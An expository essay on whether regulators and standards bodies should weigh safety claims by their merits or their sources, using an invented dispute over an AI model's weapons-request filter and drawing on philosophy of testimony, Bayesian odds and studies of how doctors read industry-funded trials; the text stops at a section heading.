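# Judging safety claims on their merits regardless of who makes them

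## The question and the terms it uses

Judging a claim on its merits means deciding whether to accept it based on the reasons and evidence for it, regardless of who made it. Courts, scientific journals and regulators all claim to follow some version of this principle. It has no settled name, so this report calls it the *merit rule*. Philosophers defend it on grounds of fairness and truth. It is fairly easy to follow when evaluators can check everything themselves, but in safety regulation they often can't. The people who know most about a product are usually those who built it, and they usually want to sell it.

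An evaluator who receives a safety claim has to decide, at each step of her work, how to treat its source. She may be able to ignore the source, she may have to count it as part of the evidence, or she may use it only to decide where to look harder and then judge the claim on what she finds.

### One claim, three parties

In an invented case, a company develops an AI model and fits it with a safety filter that must block requests for help with making weapons. To meet the stated standard, the filter must stop at least 99 in every 100 such requests in a prescribed test. The developer tells a regulator that the filter meets the standard. An auditor whom the developer hired confirms this, but an employee of the developer writes to the regulator and denies it.

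All three are talking about the same filter and the same number. They differ in access (what each could inspect for itself), in what they stand to gain or lose, and in what the regulator knows about their past statements.

| Party | Access | Interest | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the filter, holds every test result and chooses which to submit | Can release and sell the model if the regulator agrees | Earlier submissions, which the regulator can compare with what happened afterwards |
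| Auditor | Saw the systems, records and staff that the developer opened to it, for a few weeks | Takes its fee from the developer and wants more clients, but loses them if a bad report comes to light | Past reports on several companies |
| Employee | Saw her own team's work and internal messages, perhaps including tests that nobody submitted | Risks her job; may also hold a grievance | None: this is her first disclosure |

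No source is best in every respect. The developer knows the most but also has the most to gain, and the employee, who takes a risk by speaking, saw only a small part of the work.

Different readers need these accounts for different purposes. A regulator decides whether a particular company may release its model, on what conditions, and whether to investigate or penalise the company later. A standards body decides what the standard requires, including which test to run, how many requests to include, and why the threshold should be 99 in 100 rather than 95. It normally leaves others to find out whether a particular filter passes.

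This makes the merit rule easier for the standards body to apply, at least sometimes. If a company argues that the test should include requests in several languages, the committee can assess that reason for itself, whatever the company sells. The regulator has to settle a fact about one filter, and it cannot check much of what it hears about that fact. But the committee is also asked to take a company's word when the company says that 99 in 100 is technically out of reach.

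### Claims, arguments, evidence and testimony

A claim is a statement that someone puts forward as true, such as "the filter meets the standard". An argument is a claim together with the reasons, or premises, offered for it. Evidence is anything an evaluator can observe that is more or less probable if the claim is true than if it is false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) gives the example of an argument that a drug is safe because a medical journal has reported fifty studies that found no side effects. The claim is that the drug is safe, and the fifty studies are the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, made up of many claims and premises, with evidence for each step.

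Philosophers use the word "testimony" broadly, to cover whatever we learn from "a speaker's say-so", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls it. An evaluator needs a narrower sense, in which testimony is a statement that she cannot check and can accept only on the speaker's word. Whether a sentence counts as testimony therefore depends partly on her situation. For example, "The filter stopped 994 of 1,000 requests" is testimony if a regulator has nothing else to go on. If the regulator also has the filter and the test requests, the same sentence becomes a prediction that it can test in an afternoon.

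Arguments often include premises that rest on testimony. Anyone can check that the logic of such an argument is sound, but those premises still depend on somebody's word. According to the textbook chapter *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, some personal features of an arguer matter when we depend on that person's testimony to decide whether to accept the premises.

### Attacks on the source

Introductory logic courses teach the merit rule mostly through its violations. The best known is the *ad hominem* (Latin for "to the person"), in which someone rejects a view because of a failing or circumstance of the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives examples of three versions. In the abusive version, critics dismiss Thompson's plan for a wetland because she was arrested for hunting without a licence. In the circumstantial version, factory owners produce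 studies showing that their pollution is within the law, and critics dismiss the studies as self-serving, although they may be sound. In the *tu quoque* ("you too"), we ignore a neighbour's advice to exercise because she doesn't exercise. The factory studies are very close to the developer's test results.

The genetic fallacy is the same mistake applied to any source of a claim, such as a newspaper or an institution. The university textbook chapter *Arguments X* gives the example of advice not to believe a *Wall Street Journal* report that lower taxes boost growth, on the ground that the paper always takes the Republican side. Accepting a claim solely because of its source is also the genetic fallacy. A regulator commits it by accepting an audit only because the audit firm is famous, just as it would by discarding the developer's tests unread.

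In 1882, W. S. Jevons gave an early version of the modern definition, writing that an ad hominem argument rests "not upon the merit of the case" but on the character or position of the people involved. His example was a solicitor who tells a barrister that they have no case and that he should abuse the other side's attorney. Hitchcock quotes the passage in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* and shows that this usage is recent. For most of the history of logic, arguing ad hominem meant arguing from what your opponent had already conceded, which logicians considered legitimate but limited.

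Several logicians now think that the textbooks went too far in rejecting personal attacks. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, takes the case of a witness in court. The jurors cannot see what she saw, so they have to rely on her honesty. A cross-examiner who shows that she has often lied gives them a good reason to believe her less. Walton treats the personal attack as a pattern of argument that sometimes works and sometimes fails. To tell which, he asks how well the evidence supports the allegation, whether the person's argument depends on their credibility at all, and whether the critic is concluding that the argument is worthless or only that the person's word deserves less weight.

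He applies them to a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child would be wrong to reject the whole argument by answering "you smoke yourself", because the evidence about diseased lungs does not depend on the parent's habits. The child could still fairly doubt the parent's sincerity.

In the filter case, the developer might answer the employee's letter by pointing out, truthfully, that it refused her a promotion in the spring. If the letter contains only her word that the filter fails, her grievance bears on how far to believe her. If she attached the test requests and the regulator can run them, the results don't depend on her grievance. Either way, the grievance doesn't show that the filter works. The same reasoning applies to the developer's commercial interest, although a party with an interest can also choose which true results to show.

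Hitchcock goes further than Walton and denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy at all. A fallacy, he says, has to be a mistake that people make with some frequency and that takes others in, and hardly anyone really reasons from "she is biased" to "she is wrong". One of his cases is a public talk on climate change in 2005. A slide stated that almost all criticisms of climate predictions had the backing of people with much to lose from a change in policy. Hitchcock suggested to the speaker afterwards that such a remark is typically a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments very carefully, and the speaker agreed emphatically. I'd call this thin evidence were it the only case

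A sceptic might reply, with some reason, that when the speaker was asked at the talk what the audience should conclude, he said that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth", and that he accepted the milder reading only after Hitchcock offered it. Still, an evaluator can usefully apply the milder reading by using a party's interest to decide where to check, then judging the claim by what the check finds.

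The textbooks have a reason to be strict. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even when people recognise that it is irrelevant. An evaluator who considers the source at all may give it far more weight than she intended.

### Three meanings of the merit rule

"Judge the argument and not the arguer" can mean different things, so two people can endorse it and still disagree about what a regulator should do.

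Judging claims on their merits can mean *equal hearing*, in which the evaluator admits and reads every party's argument. For example, a regulator reads an employee's two-page letter as well as the developer's three-hundred-page submission. Pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion with rules, has a similar rule that neither side may prevent the other from expressing its view. Equal hearing also has a practical benefit. Hahn and colleagues note that if people suppress arguments, nobody may hear the strongest one.

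Judging safety claims regardless of who makes them can mean using *equal criteria*, where the evaluator tests every party's argument against the same written standards. If a claim about a filter's success rate needs a complete test log behind it, so does a claim about its failure rate. This is less even-handed in practice than it seems, because the developer owns the logs and an employee may have no way to get them.

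Or it can mean *equal weight*, meaning that the same words or data change the evaluator's belief by the same amount, whoever supplies them. On this reading, "the filter stops 99 in 100" should persuade the regulator equally whether the developer or the auditor writes it.

Most disputes are about whether claims deserve equal weight. Few people will defend leaving a letter unopened because of who sent it, or secretly holding one company to a higher threshold. But a regulator who hears everybody and applies the same written standards to them all may still have to decide whom to believe. Rules of discussion don't help much here because, as Hahn and colleagues observe, they cover the participants' rights and obligations, not how much each of them knows. Advice on a medical treatment deserves more weight when it comes from a doctor than from an anonymous blog.

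Ordinary readers seem to agree. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another of something, for instance that a new drug is safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. Ratings were higher with more experiments and with the better source, and the source made the larger difference. Strong evidence also counted for more when it came from *Science*. The experiment can't establish that the students were right, and a junk email is an extreme case. But it suggests that people would have to give up a habit they consider reasonable in order to give claims literally equal weight whatever their source.

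### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Whether the habit *is* reasonable is partly a question about probability, and it takes only a little arithmetic to state it.

Odds are another way of writing a probability: the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief, then comes down to one multiplication:

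odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the example claim is that the developer's filter meets its stated standard, with a starting probability of 50%. This figure is chosen for convenience and is not an estimate of how often real safeguards work. The regulator runs its own short test, which a filter passes 90% of the time if it meets the standard and 30% of the time if it falls short. The developer's filter passes. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1 and the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

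Counting cases gives the same answer. With 100 good filters and 100 bad ones, 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones pass. So 90 of the 120 filters that pass, or 75%, are good.

A failed test would have changed the regulator's estimate more. Good filters fail 10% of the time and bad ones 70%, a ratio of 1 to 7, so the probability would have dropped to 12.5%. The final probability also depends on the starting one. If the regulator had started at 10%, the same pass, with its ratio of 3, would have raised the probability only to 25%. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of exactly 1 and changes nothing, however impressive it looks.

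Giving a statement equal weight means using the same likelihood ratio for it whoever makes it. Suppose the regulator has not run the test, and the developer writes to say that the filter passed. The regulator has observed only the letter, so it has to ask how probable the letter is if the filter is good and how probable it is if the filter is bad. If this developer would send the same letter in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the probability that the filter is good stays at 50%. If the developer reports every result faithfully, an identically worded letter is worth as much as the test, and the regulator can raise the probability to 75%.

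The regulator still can't tell from this which developer it is dealing with. The numbers that go into the formula are degrees of belief, so two competent officials might put the ratio for the same letter at 2 and at 5, which would leave them at 67% and 83%. Walton argues, as a deeper objection, that much everyday reasoning rests on what normally holds, subject to exceptions that nobody can list or assign probabilities to in advance. For example, the auditor may turn out to have tested last year's version of the filter, when nobody had assigned a probability to that. A defender of the probabilities can answer that the regulator should revise its ratio when it finds out, which is true but doesn't help it beforehand. A more modest reason to write the ratios down is that the two officials can then see that they agree about the test and disagree about the developer.

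## What judging on merit asks of a public body, and why

Two officials who agree about a test but disagree about the developer could end their dispute by giving every party's word equal weight. Several well-known arguments seem to support this rule, but most were written with parliaments, newspapers and laboratories in mind. A regulator has to decide by a deadline, usually about facts that other people observed, so whether the arguments apply to it depends on what they assume.

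### Mill on hearing opponents

In *On Liberty*, his 1859 defence of free discussion, Mill starts from the premise that nobody is infallible. Someone who refuses to hear an opinion because she is sure it is false treats her own certainty as absolute. He adds that a mistaken opinion often contains some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even when people are entirely right, if nobody contests their view they will come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.

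Mill's premise about fallibility applies to a regulator that leaves an employee's letter unread, although he was writing about governments and publics that suppress opinions. The regulator suppresses nothing, since the employee can still go to a newspaper, but discarding the letter takes the same confidence as banning it.

Mill also thinks people must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and will argue as well as they can, not just from their own side with the refutations attached. A regulator doesn't meet this standard if it reads the developer's summary of an employee's complaint and the developer's answer, but never the complaint itself. If nobody opposes a view, Mill wants someone to invent the best objections, and he cites the devil's advocate whom the Catholic Church heard before it declared anyone a saint.

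All of this supports giving everyone an equal hearing, but Mill doesn't limit how much a listener must hear, and a regulator with eight staff and 40,000 comments needs a limit. It could group the comments by the point they make and read each point properly once, which seems to preserve what Mill cared about.

Some of Mill's remarks also support equal criteria. He complains that people condemn sarcasm and abuse only in those who attack the prevailing opinion. He thinks readers should condemn bigotry or lack of candour wherever they find it, "not inferring these vices from the side which a person takes". A regulator that presumed a submission dishonest merely because a company wrote it would break this rule. Mill also thinks that suppressing facts is far worse than rudeness, but that people constantly do it in good faith. An evaluator can therefore look for missing results without accusing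 anybody.

Mill rejected giving everyone's opinion equal weight. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that 99 people in 100 can't judge a question that is not self-evident. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he wrote that everyone ought to have a voice, but that an equal voice is "a totally different proposition". He proposed extra votes for graduates, professionals and people in skilled occupations. He refused to tie these votes to property and wanted an examination through which the poorest person could earn them.

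Hardly anyone would defend Mill's scheme now. He assumed that an employer is on average more intelligent than a labourer because he works with his head, and this use of occupation as a proxy for intelligence let in a prejudice. Two of his remarks are still useful. He thought people will accept that someone else's opinion counts for more if they can understand the grounds for this and see that they are just. He also conceded that it is "impossible" to decide which of two individuals is wiser, and that such judgments can be made only roughly, for large groups. This concession counts against grading witnesses one at a time.

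### Merton's impersonal criteria

The American sociologist Robert Merton described a norm of science he called universalism at a time when German officials were sorting physics into Aryan and non-Aryan. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) wrote that scientists must subject every claim, whatever its source, to "preestablished impersonal criteria", meaning that it must fit what they observe and what they have already confirmed. The claimant's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities are "as such irrelevant". He gives the example that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia.

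This is a direct statement of equal criteria. The word "preestablished" is important for a standards body because a committee that fixes the threshold at 99 in 100 before anyone submits results can't adjust it afterwards to let a favoured company through or keep a disliked one out.

Merton says there is no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thinks fraud is rare in science because other experts can verify results, and cheats can expect them to try. Later cases of fabricated data suggest he was too confident about how rare it is, but his explanation shows that universalism needs open results and readers who are able to check them. Merton treats secrecy as a breach of another scientific norm. He also expects experts to abuse their authority more when they address laypeople, who often cannot tell genuine claims to authority from spurious ones.

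A regulator, like a layperson, cannot check a developer's safety claims when the developer keeps its test logs as a trade secret. The regulator can apply equal criteria by demanding complete logs from every developer, but it has no evidence to judge until they arrive. Merton does not say how far to believe the developer in the meantime. His list of irrelevant attributes also omits interest and access, although "personal qualities" is vague enough that readers could dispute whether it covers interest.

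### Habermas and Cohen on argument among equals

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted discussions in which nothing decides the outcome except what he called the unforced force of the better argument. His premise is that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted certain conditions. If I try to convince you by reasons while making sure that nobody who disagrees can speak, what I do contradicts what I claim to be doing. In an essay of 1983 on discourse ethics he took over a list of such conditions from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

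- Everyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, wishes and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

These conditions are a demanding form of equal hearing, because they cover pressure on the person making a claim as well as the public body's willingness to consider it. An employee who would lose her severance pay for writing to the regulator does not have an equal hearing, even if the regulator reads everything it receives.

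They do not require the listener to believe everyone equally, and another part of Habermas's theory suggests that she shouldn't. He says a speaker claims at once that her statement is true, that it is appropriate to make, and that she means it. Discussion can test the first two claims, but her sincerity shows only in whether she goes on to act consistently with what she said. So on his account, a regulator that has to rely on somebody's sincerity should look at that person's conduct.

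Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, turned a similar ideal into an account of when collective decisions are legitimate. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes his definition, in which citizens justify the terms of their association to one another "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, describes an ideal procedure for doing this. It is free in that participants regard only its results as binding, and reasoned in that they must give reasons for and against proposals and let those reasons decide. The participants are formally equal because the rules give everyone the same standing to propose and criticise, and substantively equal because wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute. They aim at agreement and vote if they can't reach it.

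Cohen's premise is that political power belongs to citizens jointly, so they owe each other reasons for using it. A consensus that falls short of the conditions carries little authority, as the conference paper *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) also argues. If everyone on a standards committee agrees because one member company pays for the others' research, outsiders can learn very little from the agreement.

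In Cohen's account, citizens have equal standing to offer reasons, but their reasons are not equally good, and the procedure exists to separate the better ones from the worse. His argument therefore supports giving everyone an equal hearing and, because the rules single nobody out, judging everyone's reasons by the same criteria. It would be odd to also require that every factual claim be equally persuasive.

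The ideal of deliberative democracy contains a tension that matters to regulators. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Lafont observes that the ideal requires decisions that are both good for the people and made by them. A regulator with a perfect test of filters could get the facts right without hearing from anyone, but the people who have to live with the released model could still complain that nobody had asked them how much risk they would accept.

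### Fricker on being believed too little

Someone can get a full hearing and still be disbelieved for bad reasons. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer's prejudice leads the hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. The cases that concern Fricker most involve prejudice about the speaker's social identity. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jurors disbelieve Tom Robinson, a black defendant, despite good evidence that he is telling the truth. Prejudice can also be narrower. She imagines scientific journal referees who are dogmatically hostile to one research method and therefore give too little credibility to authors who use it.

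A hearer who responds reasonably to misleading evidence about a speaker has made an honest mistake. The speaker is unlucky, but the hearer has not wronged her in this way.

Suppose the letter about the filter comes from a contract worker who labels test results for the developer, earns little, and writes in her second language. She reports that the team left out the worst results. A fair reader would judge such a letter four times as likely if the filter falls short of the standard as if it meets it. A reader who started with a 50% estimate that the filter meets the standard should then lower it to 20%. An official who associates clumsy English with muddled thinking might judge the letter only 1.5 times as likely, and so lower the same estimate only to 40%. If his office opens an investigation whenever the estimate is under 30%, his prejudice prevents an investigation that a fair reading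 would have led to.

The dismissed employee is a harder case. The generalisation that former staff hold grudges has some truth in it, and Fricker accepts that stereotypes can be reliable and that hearers may use them. A stereotype becomes a prejudice when the hearer keeps it despite contrary evidence. To test for this, one can ask what would change the official's mind. If he learns that she raised the same concern in writing six months before the company dismissed her, a grudge over the dismissal can't explain the concern, and he should believe her more. If he still rejects the letter because it comes from a disgruntled ex-employee, he is no longer responding to evidence about her.

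Fricker's remedy is for the hearer to notice the likely effect of prejudice and correct for it, usually by raising the speaker's credibility to what it would have been without the prejudice. If the hearer can't tell how far to raise it, she can suspend judgment and look for more evidence. The aim is accuracy, so the contract worker's letter should count for as much as it deserves, which may be much more than the developer's. If the developer's letter is uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1, a rule that gave both letters equal weight would treat the worker's as uninformative too, and so do her the injustice Fricker describes.

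Overrating the developer can also harm the worker. Fricker doesn't normally count excessive credibility as an injustice of this kind. The philosopher José Medina has objected that credibility is comparative, and the arithmetic supports his objection when two parties contradict each other. The regulator multiplies the same odds by both likelihood ratios, so an inflated ratio for the developer cancels part of the effect of the worker's testimony.

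### Sanders and Young on articulate parties

The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that the standards of good argument are often not neutral in practice, which would make prejudice harder to deal with. She drew on studies of American juries, where one might expect equality because every juror hears the same evidence and has one vote. In those studies, women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less often than well-off white men, and their fellow jurors interrupted and dismissed them more and almost never chose them as foreman. Sanders concluded that more deliberation could entrench inequality. She proposed that people should also be able to describe their own experience in their own way, without having to argue for a common position. She called this testimony, and listeners may well be able to check some of it.

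The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished two kinds of exclusion. In external exclusion, people are kept out of a discussion. In internal exclusion, they are present, but the others ignore or patronise them because of how they speak. Young thought that deliberative theorists prized calm, orderly and general speech, which people mostly learn through education and professional life. She wanted discussions to include greeting (publicly acknowledging the other participants), rhetoric and storytelling as well.

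In *Language, Power, and Persuasion*, Kohn extends the criticism to the assumption that rational consensus reached through discussion should guide politics at all. *Inequality is Always in the Room* describes the ideal as one in which participants need not filter what they say to suit existing imbalances of power. A contract worker who has to restate her complaint in the vocabulary of the developer's safety case has already filtered it, and may have lost her point in doing so.

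For a regulator, the objection bears hardest on equal criteria, since a rule that demands complete test logs favours the party that owns them.

One reply from deliberative democrats, made by Cohen and quoted in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Farrell 2009), is that unequal power is a problem for applying the ideal and not a fault in it. Cohen says that he and Habermas "stipulated away" inequality to describe what reasoned decision-making is. Real institutions must then give people grounds for confidence that reasons will prevail, and gross inequality destroys that confidence. Cohen's example is that firms that can move their investment elsewhere at almost no cost are unlikely to reason in good faith with workers about labour standards. A developer that can release its model in another country is in a similar position.

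Cohen concludes that pressure is sometimes necessary to make a party listen, but he denies that this turns reasoning into bargaining. A mathematician may need an espresso to concentrate on a theorem, he says, but the validity of the proof doesn't depend on caffeine. By the same reasoning, a regulator may need the power to refuse a release before a developer will engage with its questions. One of Farrell's readers replied that fear distorts political judgment in a way that coffee doesn't distort a proof. This seems right about negotiations, where a frightened party may agree to anything. The objection matters less when the regulator uses its power to obtain the filter and runs the test itself, because the developer's fear cannot change how many requests the filter blocks.

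A regulator can help people meet its standard of proof before it knows what they will claim. It could pay for a translator, assign an engineer to help any member of the public draft a technical comment, or obtain the logs itself when someone without access says what is in them. Another reader objected that nobody can adjust a procedure in favour of the weaker party without deciding in advance that the weaker party is right. That would be a serious problem if the regulator lowered its standard of proof for employees, but these measures leave the standard unchanged.

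John Dryzek, a deliberative theorist, accepts storytelling and rhetoric so long as they don't coerce anyone and can connect one person's experience to something more general. This answers much of Young's complaint about public policy. Dryzek's standard works less well for claims about rates, because no number of stories can show that a filter stops 99 requests in 100. A regulator can still use stories to decide which requests to try.

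Another reply, which draws on Merton, is that the bias critics point to is a fault only if claims should be judged on merit. In 1914, after 93 German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto, scientists in the warring countries accused one another of bias and incompetence. Merton points out that national bias is a fault only by the standard of universalism and counts as patriotism by another. Sanders's jury findings are disturbing for a similar reason, since people discounted what jurors said because of who they were, which anyone who believes in the merit rule is already committed to condemning. This reply defends the principle, but not an agency that follows it only on paper.

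### Longino and Anderson on unequal authority

The philosopher of science Helen Longino argues that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions. People rarely notice their own assumptions, but critics who don't share them can expose them. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she says a community of inquirers needs recognised venues for criticism, publicly stated standards, "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, and "uptake", meaning that its views change in response to criticism over time. Some public bodies already have similar rules, such as a legal duty to answer comments or a requirement that standards committees balance their membership.

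Longino's earlier work asked for equality of intellectual authority. She later tempered this to let people's authority differ with what they know, but not with their social position or economic power. On a committee choosing the test for filters, a member who has spent ten years breaking into such systems may have more say over which attacks to include, but a member must not gain influence because their employer pays for the secretariat. Uptake also requires critics to respond to the answers they receive rather than simply repeat themselves.

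In Longino's account, people get a nearly equal hearing and are held to the same standards, but their views carry different weight for reasons that the community can defend. Her account fits a standards body better than a regulator, because the communities she describes can go on criticising for decades and share the evidence they argue about.

In a 2011 article, the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson discusses how laypeople who can't take part in a scientific argument should assess scientific testimony. Good laws on matters such as climate change depend on science that few citizens can evaluate. Citizens in a democracy have the final say on those laws, so they must judge whom to believe. Anderson argues that they can do this with a basic high-school education and internet access, because they can investigate the speakers without mastering the science.

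She has citizens first judge a speaker's expertise, on a scale from laypeople at the bottom to leading researchers in the relevant field at the top. They then judge honesty, counting conflicts of interest, past fraud and cherry-picked data against the speaker. They also judge what she calls epistemic responsibility, which is mostly about how someone behaves in an argument, for instance whether he submits his work to other experts and whether he answers objections or keeps repeating claims that others have refuted. Finally, they ask whether the trustworthy experts agree.

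Anderson's case directly challenges reading the merit rule as equal weight for every source, since she argues that citizens who ignore the source give up the only evidence they can use. But her method is hard to apply to one filter made by one company. The developer ranks first on expertise but poorly on conflict of interest, and the criteria don't say how to weigh one against the other. There is also no large body of independent researchers whose agreement could settle the matter, as there is for the climate.

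A more general worry is that to check whether an expert has usually been right, you need some other way of knowing what was true, and if you have that you hardly need the expert. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by waiting. It couldn't verify what the developer said about last year's filter at the time, but a year of use may since have shown who was right. A harder worry to answer is that degrees and posts reflect status as well as knowledge. The contract worker would rank near the bottom of Anderson's scale of expertise, but she knows more than most professors about which results the team left out.

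### Whether any of this establishes equal weight

A regulator can respect an auditor and an employee equally without giving their claims equal weight. Estlund (2007) opens *Democratic Authority* with Mill's sentence about the wiser man's claim to superior weight, and replies that knowing better does not entitle anyone to rule. That reply defends an equal vote against Mill's scheme, but it does not require the regulator to find everyone equally credible, because finding the auditor's word more informative does not give the auditor any power over the employee. She has a complaint if the regulator ignored or misjudged her, but not merely because someone else was in a better position to know.

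Judging on merit means giving speakers equal weight when anyone can rerun the test and follow all the reasoning, because it then makes no difference who presented the argument. Merton's universalism and Habermas's idea of the better argument are most convincing in this case. But the equal weight is justified by the checking, so the regulator has no reason to extend it to statements it can't check. Equal weight also follows when the regulator knows nothing that distinguishes two speakers, but only until it learns what each was able to inspect.

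I think the best argument for giving claims equal weight is distrust of the evaluator. Mill admitted that we can't rank two individuals, and Fricker shows how prejudice influences such judgments, so perhaps officials shouldn't try. Suppose the developer says that the filter meets the standard, the employee says that it doesn't, and neither has influenced the other. Nobody in the office knows the correct likelihood ratios, by which the developer's letter should multiply the odds that the filter meets the standard by 1.2 and the employee's should divide them by 4.

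| How the regulator weighs the two letters | Developer's letter | Employee's letter | Probability that the filter meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.2 in favour | 4 against | 23% |
| Equally | 3 in favour | 3 against | 50% |
| With a prejudice for the company | 4 in favour | 1.5 against | 73% |

Giving equal weight is wrong here, but less wrong than the prejudiced official's weighting. An agency with good reason to think its staff are biased might sensibly prefer it. But that argument depends on how biased the staff are, and an official who got the ratios between the weights even roughly right would do better than the rule.

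A well-resourced party could also exploit the rule. If every statement counts the same, the developer can have ten engineers write in. Ten letters at a ratio of 3 each multiply the odds by 59,049, which restores the advantage of money that troubled Sanders. The regulator could count the ten letters as one, because they come from colleagues repeating the same test report, but it can only do that by looking at who sent them.

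An agency that distrusts its own judgment can also apply equal criteria to the sources themselves. Its officials would answer the same written questions about what each party could inspect, what it stands to gain and whether its earlier statements proved accurate. They would then record how the answers affected the weight they gave that party's word. This would meet Mill's condition that people should be able to understand why someone else's word counted for more. The employee could read the reasons for discounting her letter and reply that she had raised the problem months before she lost her job.

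## Reading a submission without its author's name

An official who records why she discounted a letter may be mistaken about her own reasons. Researchers measure how a name affects readers by giving people the same text and changing only its stated source.

### Doctors and drug-company money

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, ran such an experiment on American doctors. They approached 503 internists (specialists in adult medicine), and 269 responded. They invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote abstracts of fictional clinical trials. Each drug had three trials, one each of high, medium and low rigour, which differed in features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. In every trial the drug showed a similar, statistically significant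 benefit.

Each abstract came in three versions, making 27 abstracts in total. One version didn't mention funding, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) as the funder, and one named a large drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. Every doctor read three abstracts, one for each drug, with the levels of rigour and the funding statements combined at random.

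The doctors recognised rigour and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a stronger trial, but they also marked down company-funded trials. The odds that a doctor would call a trial highly rigorous were 0.63 times as high when the abstract disclosed company funding as when it didn't mention funding. The odds ratio was 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe the drug. If half of all doctors would prescribe a drug when funding isn't mentioned, a ratio of 0.68 means that about 40% would do so when a company paid for the trial. The gap was wider between company and NIH funding, with doctors about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors downgraded strong and weak trials by similar amounts. According to MDedge's *Just say no*, 76% of the doctors had received support from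 the industry themselves.

Two later experiments in Europe did not find this discount. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, had 354 French general practitioners each read one of 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. Naming the company made almost no difference to the doctors' confidence. Listing the authors' financial ties as well lowered their confidence by 0.4 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. But the researchers had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate discount.

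Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists assess an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. Those who saw that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and those who didn't see this rated it at 4.76. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence study results (8.0 out of 10 on average). They seem to have held a general belief about companies without applying it to the abstract. The trial's result made more difference than its funding to their credibility ratings, which averaged 4.29 when the new drug beat the old one and 5.10 when it didn't.

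The difference may have arisen because each American doctor saw three abstracts with three different funding statements, which made the contrast hard to miss. An official who might overlook a submission's source when reading one a month may react strongly to it when comparing three on the same day.

### Whether the discount was a mistake

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the American experiment, thought the doctors were wrong. In an editorial called "Believe the Data", he argued that a trial's validity should depend on its design, the quality of its data and analysis, and "the fairness of results reporting", not on who paid for it. He added that patients had put themselves at risk to provide the data, so doctors owed them the courtesy of believing it. Kesselheim and colleagues also worried that, because companies have paid for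 many important trials, doctors who are too sceptical may be slow to act on good results.

Brody (2012), in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*, replied that readers usually can't see how a company has distorted its results. He wrote that someone might have to work through 8,500 pages of data to find out what is misleading in a seven-page article. In *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, a doctor listed things an abstract can hide. The company may have left other trials unpublished, swapped the main outcome for one that looked better, or compared its drug with a weak rival. A trial can have any of these faults and still be large, randomised and blinded.

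One of Drazen's own criteria, fair reporting, supports his critics. A reader who has only the abstract can't check it, so the funding gives that reader evidence about something Drazen agrees is relevant. This also explains why doctors might reasonably discount strong trials as much as weak ones. Drazen's point about the patients is weaker. They contributed all the data, and a doctor doesn't disrespect them by suspecting that the company published only part of it.

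The critics' argument doesn't justify the doctors' rating the company's trials as less rigorous, since the abstracts stated the main features of the design regardless of who funded the trial. A careful reader would give the design the same rating and then lower her confidence in the result for a separate reason. The experiment also doesn't show how much she should lower it, because an invented drug has no true effect to compare with the doctors' beliefs. The surgeon David Gorski, writing in Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*, guessed that the doctors were about right or slightly too sceptical. The right amount depends on how far companies' published trials overstate their results, which researchers have measured separately.

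A regulator is better placed than these doctors because it can demand the trial protocol and raw data and judge the reporting directly.

### Famous authors

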